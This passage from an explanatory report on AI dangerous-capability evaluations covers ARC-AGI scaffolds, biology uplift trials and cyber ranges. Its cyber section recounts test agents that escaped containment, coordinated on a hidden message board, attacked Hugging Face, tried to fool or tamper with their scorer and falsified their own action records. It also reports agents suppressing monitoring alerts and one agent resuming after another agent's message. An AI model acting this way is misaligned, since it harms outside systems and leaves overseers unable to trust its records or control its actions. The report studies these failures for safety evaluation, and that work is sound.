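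A simpler justification for the adapter is that it tests a model as its customers use it. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and it did not invent the two settings for ARC-AGI-3. The comparison with humans also supports using the adapter. ARC Prize's testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Under the standard scaffold, a model loses its earlier thoughts unless it writes them down. The adapter's main drawback is that outsiders can't read the reasoning it preserves, so they can't tell exactly what the model carries from one move to the next.

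A score therefore measures the model together with its scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change which model ranks first. In the latest results, reported by Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard scaffold with 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With their adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. The standard score is better for comparing how models cope with the same restrictions, while the adapter score is better for estimating what a model can do. Elicitation in a dangerous-capability evaluation has that second aim, since an attacker has no reason to choose a scaffold that makes the model forget its plans.

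ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra also invented a compact notation for recording objects, controls and plans. ARC Prize calls this a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

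### What ARC-AGI can tell someone worried about danger

ARC-AGI has no threat model, so a perfect score requires no knowledge of pathogens or computer security. The test also cannot measure uplift, because the models complete it without a human user.

A high score may not indicate a powerful model. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the winning entry's score in 2025.

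A low ARC-AGI score is poor evidence that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8% in July 2026, when it could already solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems the same month. The 7.8% did not show that such models were unable to cope with unfamiliar situations, partly because the score depended on the scaffold. A model can also be dangerous in fields it knows well.

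ARC-AGI-3 is more informative about autonomy. It measures a simple form of one ability on ARC Evals' list for autonomous replication, dropping a failed strategy, because a player who sticks with a wrong theory of the game makes no progress. Astra's results remove one reason to expect an agent to get stuck when it meets something new. They are much weaker evidence that it could survive on the internet, where the problems have no fixed solution and people would be trying to shut it down.

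The test is probably most useful as a warning that models are improving quickly. Under the standard scaffold, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. A rise like that is a good reason to repeat tests for specific dangers sooner than planned, since older results may no longer apply. The scaffold has to stay the same between runs, or a change of settings could look like a large gain in ability. The test also can't detect further gains once models reach the top of the scale. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

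ARC Prize says that its tools guide industry decisions about research, safety and policy, but its testing policy does not identify any such decision. An ARC-AGI score would make a poor capability threshold in a safety framework because a score of 90% on puzzle games does not call for any particular safeguard. A threshold for help with biological weapons, by contrast, calls for safeguards such as blocking dangerous questions and protecting the model's weights.

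ARC-AGI's main practical advantage is its harmless content. ARC Prize can publish its code, recordings of the models' games and data from its human testers, so outsiders can check much of its work. It keeps some games secret only to protect the scores. If those games leaked, ARC Prize would have to make new ones, but nobody would be in danger.

The methods that the competition encourages are less clearly harmless. Winners must publish their solutions to collect their prizes, and some solutions could improve agents of any kind, including a criminal's. In the winning paper in 2026, for example, a model could use code to search a complete record of what it had seen and done. The added risk is probably small, because AI companies are already building similar features into their products. Specialised methods may also not work well elsewhere. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won a mid-year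 prize for ARC-AGI-3, found that hand-made tools did more harm than good and that most of its gains came from better underlying models and from letting them see the games as images.

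## Measuring how much a model helps its users

ARC-AGI and METR's software tasks measure what a model can do by itself. In biology and chemistry, the main fear is that a person who could not make a weapon alone might do so with a model's help. A chatbot cannot do laboratory work, so its knowledge is dangerous only if someone can act on it correctly. Researchers began with question sets, which are cheap and need no participants, then moved to written plans, and later to experiments in which people work in a real laboratory with or without a model.

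### Question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry. Its designers wanted it to help with "unlearning", in which developers remove such knowledge from a trained model. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) thought that many of the questions resembled a science quiz. A model with a high score knows relevant facts, but may not be able to help anyone use them.

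The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, comes closer to measuring practical help. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, often include pictures, and are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026).

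Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than WMDP because it covers the practical knowledge that laboratory work requires. But experts write its questions, and they know which details matter and what to call them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask, or may not notice that the answer is wrong. Some test questions are also artificial. One part of LAB-Bench, another common biology test, requires models to find mistakes that the designers inserted into published laboratory procedures, but an attacker could read the correct version.

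As with other proxy tasks, a poor score can be stronger evidence than a good one, but the best models no longer get poor scores. AISI reports that the best models beat its expert baseline by up to 60% on open-ended biology and chemistry questions, and are up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Yet automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, by Ho and Berg's count.

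### Calculating uplift

Uplift is the success rate of people who have the model minus the success rate of people who have only ordinary tools, such as search engines and textbooks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that uplift should be a core measure in AI safety. Companies often ask experts to judge how harmful a model's answers are, or hire "red teams" to provoke dangerous answers. A red team usually stops once the model has produced something harmful, without testing whether a web search would have turned up the same material or whether a user could have acted on it.

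Researchers can measure how much a model helps its users by randomly assigning people to a group with the model or a group without it. If participants chose their own group, the more skilled or determined people might choose the model, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the model.

Suppose 150 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with a model. Twelve of the 75 people with the model succeed (16%), as do eight of the 75 without it (10.7%). The measured uplift is about 5 percentage points. Its standard error is

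√(0.16 × 0.84 / 75 + 0.107 × 0.893 / 75) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from about −5 to +16 points. The interval includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant difference. But the data are compatible both with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that more than doubles their chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size, the researchers would need about 630 people in each group.

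Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for this problem by recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Behavioural scientists usually worry most about announcing an effect that doesn't exist, but in a safety test missing a real one is worse. If the trial finds no significant difference, researchers should then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a limit set in advance. The invented trial could rule out a gain of 20 points, but not one of 10.

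Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio rather than a difference, dividing performance with the model by performance without it. The invented trial has a ratio of 1.5. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks with different scoring systems, but they can mislead when few people succeed. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the first adds 4 percentage points and the second adds 60. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model gives people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial it might only mean that one participant was lucky.

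They also recommend testing the model alone on the same tasks. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time by themselves and 30% of the time with the model, while the model alone succeeds 40% of the time. The uplift is 20 points, but the users' involvement lowers the model's success rate. More skilful users might gain much more, so evaluators should not treat 20 points as the maximum uplift.

### Studies of written plans

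The early controlled studies asked people to plan an attack on paper. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most mildly compared with the internet alone, and not significantly. RAND, an American research institute, had teams play attackers and found no significant difference in viability between plans written with and without language models. Both studies date from 2024 and tested models that are now several generations old, so they provide little evidence about current risk.

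Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 measured how much the model improved people's written work on acquiring biological weapons, compared with a group that had only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, write that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and that this contributed to the company's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic called the step precautionary because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

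Ho and Berg could not work out exactly what the trial had measured. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, and the internet-only group scored 25%, so meeting the threshold would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if scores cannot exceed 100%. Anthropic had published neither the scoring rubric nor the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that companies may have to withhold test content that could help an attacker. But it would not help an attacker to know the range of scores, or whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

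Ho and Berg found Anthropic more open than its competitors. Of the eight developers they examined, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Companies also rarely ran one another's private tests, so outsiders couldn't tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial. Ho and Berg point out that companies have a reason to test too little or understate what they find, because a worrying result can slow down a release. They suggest that readers might therefore put more trust in outside testers.

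Even in a transparent planning study, a plan can look convincing and still fail in practice. AISI partly addressed this by checking in a laboratory that AI-written experimental procedures could work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for a virology experiment with AI as with the internet alone, though they would still have to carry it out.

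### Physical obstacles

Many people who doubt that chatbots will lead to biological attacks think the hardest steps are physical. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and includes physical skills that come only from practice. An attacker also needs equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. Ho and Berg criticise companies' evaluations for barely testing either obstacle.

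Ho and Berg also give several replies to the sceptics. Expert virologists do not seem to consider bodily skill much more important than the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge isn't bodily, so a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test should still worry people who think tacit knowledge is what stops attackers. Many people also already have laboratory access. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. But the tests were too weak to rule it out, so Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified.

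This is a reasonable defence of caution, but it leaves the sceptics' main claim untested. Ho and Berg thought testing it would probably require trials in which people do physical laboratory work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represented the skills needed for work with viruses. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

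The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and belonged to the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They ran without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers. Every participant had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from, and the researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

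Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Almost everyone had expected more successes and a larger effect. The table compares the result with the rates the researchers assumed when they chose the trial's size, and with forecasts by subject experts and people with strong forecasting records.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
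|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The formula used for the invented trial gives an uplift of −1.4 points, with a rough interval from −9 to +6. The 15-point gain that the forecasters expected is therefore very unlikely for beginners with these models. But the trial is much less conclusive about the ratio, whose interval is 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have doubled a small chance of success without the researchers noticing. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

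The group with models did better on more sensitive measures. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models on 21 of them. On cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial provides "some confidence there was not a large effect".

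The participants' views suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. On a task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often made mistakes and recommended the wrong materials. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

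Poor use of the models may partly explain this result. Forty per cent of the people with access to models never sent them a picture, although pictures can help diagnose a failed experiment. But the heaviest users did no better on cell culture than the rest, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

It is hard to say whether such a trial overstates or understates the danger. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also worked on separate tasks rather than a whole project. But an attacker might be more determined, take longer and learn to use the models better. Before the trial, Ho and Berg predicted that laboratory studies could be wrong in either direction for these reasons.

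### Larger gains on screen

Zhang and colleagues tested much the same generation of models and found a very large effect. Their participants answered difficult biology questions and did computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

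The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background did the question sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned only this group. The comparison with experts may also overstate how well the beginners did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use language models. These flaws make the figure of 4.16 uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of such a large gain.

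The models of mid-2025 greatly improved beginners' answers to biology questions, but Active Site detected little improvement in beginners' success in the laboratory. The difference between the tasks probably explains most of this gap. Models working alone often scored higher on the questions than the beginners who used them, so much of the measured uplift may have come from people passing on a model's answers, sometimes after making them worse. Passing on an answer can be enough when the task is to submit one, but in a laboratory the person must also do the work it describes.

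Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes, despite safeguards. The gap between the trials should reassure people only about beginners, since someone with laboratory training could make better use of a good answer.

### Keeping up with new models

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. He proposes separate trials about every six months to check whether the faster tests still predict what people can do. If the latest results were worrying, a company could tighten its safeguards before the next trial. He acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases a company cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's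 weights.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so laboratory trials are not unusually expensive. He thinks people who can run them are scarcer than money, since Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. Trials of whether models help expert teams design new weapons would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight.

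Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, using a regression fitted to past trials. Researchers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crossed a limit. This would save a great deal of time, but there are few large trials so far to fit the regression to. The predictions could also be far too high. Active Site found that models with excellent benchmark scores produced little or no uplift, and a regression fitted mainly to on-screen trials would probably have predicted much more.

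They also want evidence that a harmless proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it for a dangerous one. They suggest, as an example, that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks it was not fitted to. That is a low bar for a safety decision, since nearly three quarters could remain unexplained.

Trials would also be easier to combine if researchers ran and reported them in the same way. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI, drawing on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. The guidelines cover transparency, repeatability and the validity of the results.

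### Comparing one model with another

Researchers now struggle to find people willing to do everyday work without AI. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower in early 2025, and in August 2025 it began a larger experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more programmers declined to take part in this experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. The programmers who benefited most from AI may have been the most likely to decline, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

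One solution is to give some participants an older model and the rest a newer one, then compare their results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same harmless task, making a program that fine-tunes an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

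Giving everyone the same task prevents one group from getting easier work. The pilot measured only how much more Fable 5 helps than Opus 4.6. To find the total uplift from Fable 5, METR would also need to know how people perform without AI. The speed-up may be smaller for research that depends more on judgement.

The AI company Reflection used a similar comparison for biological weapons in November 2026. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), beginners wrote plans for a dangerous project using either an early version of its Beam model or Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from a model people could already use. That is a sensible question, because an attacker with Kimi K3 gains little from another model that is no more helpful.

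The trial was small, one result was a significant outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Small trials can miss even large differences. In a hypothetical trial, if two of ten people succeeded with one model and five of ten with the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates would run from about −10 to +70 percentage points.

Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model gives beginners material help with biological weapons. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the analysis included no group that used only the internet. If both models had tripled people's chances of success, the difference between them would still have been zero. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

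## Testing for cyberattack skills without causing harm

An agent that can plan an attack on a computer network can often carry it out too, using the ordinary tools that an evaluation gives it, because a cyberattack requires nothing like the laboratory work in Active Site's trial. Testers can therefore measure the skill directly by letting the agent attack a target and seeing whether it gets in. But this also makes cyber skills the hardest to test safely. The agent is actually hacking during the test, not just producing text as a model does when it answers a virology question, and only containment keeps it away from real systems.

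### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that security professionals also use for practice and competitions. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or server. The agent passes if it submits the right text, so a computer can mark the test. In April 2025 no model could solve any of the professional-level challenges that AISI uses, but in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

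However, someone solving a puzzle can assume that a small program contains a weakness and that the weakness leads to the flag. A real attacker may face thousands of machines, most of them with no useful weakness.

A more realistic kind of test uses known flaws in existing software. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 tasks, each of which gives the agent a flaw to turn into a working attack that retrieves a flag. Scoring is harder because an agent may get the flag another way. The published version of ExploitGym also checks that the agent used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's own version checked only the flag. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had between them solved 700 of the tasks (78%) at least once, though any single model may have solved fewer. Some of the remaining tasks may be impossible, since it is not always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. ExploitGym also doesn't test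 whether an agent can find flaws itself, or carry out the rest of an attack after the first break-in.

Cyber ranges cover much more of an attack. AISI describes them as controlled networks that simulate real systems, in which an agent works alone over many steps towards a goal such as finding protected data. AISI's range The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI thinks would take a human professional about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Evaluators count how many attempts an agent completes and how many steps it gets through.

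Even a range leaves out some of the hardest parts of an attack. AISI's tests start after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network. The simulated networks have also generally had no live defenders to notice an agent's noisy mistakes and lock it out.

### AISI's results and the effect of the budget

In May 2026 AISI reported that a new version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Mythos Preview had each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

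Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes in ten, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 60%, and with six it runs from about 31% to 83%. The results on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the new version is better than the old one, but much stronger evidence that all three models can sometimes finish a long attack on an undefended network.

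Small differences in reliability have large effects over 32 steps. If every step had the same independent chance of success, an agent would need a 96.3% chance per step to finish 30% of its attempts, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%. Counting steps therefore gives evaluators more information than counting completed attempts. The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, so its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. The next-best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 over all its attempts.

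But the steps come in sequence, so failing an early step can hide a model's skill at later ones. On Cooling Tower, the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the test couldn't show whether it could have attacked that equipment.

The results also depend heavily on how much computing power the agent may use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a corporate and an industrial range. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used during the attempt, with no observed sign of levelling off. For example, if an agent averaged 8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and 13 with 100 million, it would average about 18 with a billion on this pattern.

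That is very different from METR's software tests, where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved little beyond 5 million tokens. A range score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its token budget. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a similar problem with AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks. The researchers said that without a cap on tokens, models would succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate the horizons reliably.

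AISI has since reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved a test called Zero Energy, so the results from May are probably well below what the best current models can do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a round of ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

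Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI gave the three researchers six days on its premises to study the agents' behaviour.

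The agents all used one internal service to install software. Some noticed traces of other agents there and turned the service into a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July they had posted over 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on.

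Most of the activity came from agents with tasks they could not solve. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned longer. This is a problem for evaluators because a generous budget, which allows longer reasoning, is also one of the best ways to find out what a model can do.

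Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read about ExploitGym's check for the intended flaw and expected the scorer to reject a flag they had got by cheating. Hundreds of them joined projects to fool or tamper with the scorer, and these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym never ran the check they expected, so the attack could not improve their scores.

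Other accounts put more weight on the agents' search for answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigation indicated the agents were trying to obtain answers to a test, and OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause. The accounts are compatible if the agents first looked for solutions and then continued because of the scorer. OpenAI says many agents did continue for that reason, days after finding the correct flag.

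Wijk and colleagues had good evidence about the agents' motives, including some 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. But the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on help from AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

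Some agents reasoned that the attack was clearly unethical and left, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, but resumed after another agent posted a message telling it to continue. It treated that message as permission, although no human had given any.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. Evaluators depend on transcripts to detect cheating and deliberate underperformance, so they need a record that the agent cannot alter.

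### Missed warnings

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity took down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which closed a known security hole and incidentally deleted the message board. But the leaders responding to the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to post messages and a new route to the internet.

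The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. On 20 July, four days after the announcement, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident and knew what to look for. Still, leaving the monitors off was a poor decision, because a monitor that only watches does not make an agent worse at hacking and would have made the test little or no less realistic.

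Other safeguards are harder to combine with a capability test. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its product's scaffold and standard instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But those instructions might also keep the model from using its full capabilities on the task itself.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents of its own. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes their internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test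 environment.

After a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system, the company blamed a similar mistake by an independent tester, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article from Rep. Lieu's office. Google has confirmed that Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test in May. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes a report that the testing company Irregular ran this test and was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Outside testers are valuable because they are independent, but one tester's mistakes can affect every developer that relies on it.

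AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so its incident did not involve an escape. AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, and had disabled some safety filters. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that on 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet.

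The cases at Anthropic and Meta are in some ways more worrying than the one at OpenAI, because a much weaker model could reach the internet through a connection that testers left open by mistake. OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown flaws to get out, which requires a very capable model. Checking for an open connection before each run takes little effort and works regardless of why a model might use the connection.

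### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also began requiring monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

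Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company went further in October and ended internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which covers both training and evaluation, describes an "offline world" with several layers of isolation. OpenAI tested this environment by having its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

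Testing containment this way makes sense, because the rebuilt service had failed within days after OpenAI fixed one known vulnerability. But the test is itself a capability evaluation and has the usual limits. Even if the attacking models find no way out, a stronger model, or the same models with a larger budget, might.

OpenAI also built a central system for halting models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it tracks all of the company's research workloads in which models produce output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is designed to stop the models if it fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's precautions for research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), these include automatically stopping a training job if monitoring detects that a model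 has reached the internet.

The 35 seconds start when a person decides to stop a job or an automatic rule triggers the stop. In July, it took eight days from the break-in at Hugging Face to notice the problem, so a fast halt would not have helped much without faster detection. Even now, unless the stop is automatic, the 30 minutes that staff have to assess a serious alert will usually matter more than the 35 seconds.

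### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His claims are based on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued.

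In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. According to Boone, Bonta also says OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, monitors need protection from the agents they track, just as transcripts do.

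OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

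The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support OpenAI's claim that the problem is common, but they don't show whether OpenAI ignored warnings. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The allegation about undisclosed incidents is harder for outsiders to assess, partly because it depends on what counts as losing control of an agent.

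### Evaluators as targets

Outside evaluators are attractive targets for criminals because they may have access to models that the public cannot use, including helpful-only versions. Charnock and colleagues worried about dishonest evaluators, but criminals could also steal an honest evaluator's access.

METR (2026) describes two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, someone stole a key for public models from a researcher's application that a fault had left open to the internet. The thief used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. It also received no bill, because a developer had given it the credits for free. METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

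In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, using AI agents to automate much of the work. They also tried to phish its staff. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made some unpublished data accessible, including sensitive models' output that METR had put in the database by accident. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers did not discover it or access any sensitive data.

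METR sorts its information and model access into four levels of sensitivity. Access to public models is on the second level. Access to unreleased models, or to models without their usual safeguards, is on the third, behind barriers that keep out most staff. The fourth is for business secrets, such as details of how a company trains its models. The researcher whose key was stolen had no access to the third or fourth level, so METR mainly lost credits. The theft could have been much more serious if the key had given the thief three weeks of access to a helpful-only model.

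Giving outsiders remote access to a helpful-only model is safer than giving them its weights, because the developer can cancel a stolen access key but cannot take back stolen weights. Cancelling a key helps only if someone notices the theft. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, begun monitoring for unusual key use and made its credentials expire sooner. It also hired a security lead and moved its public applications to separate infrastructure. An initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside the evaluations.

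### What a closed test gives up

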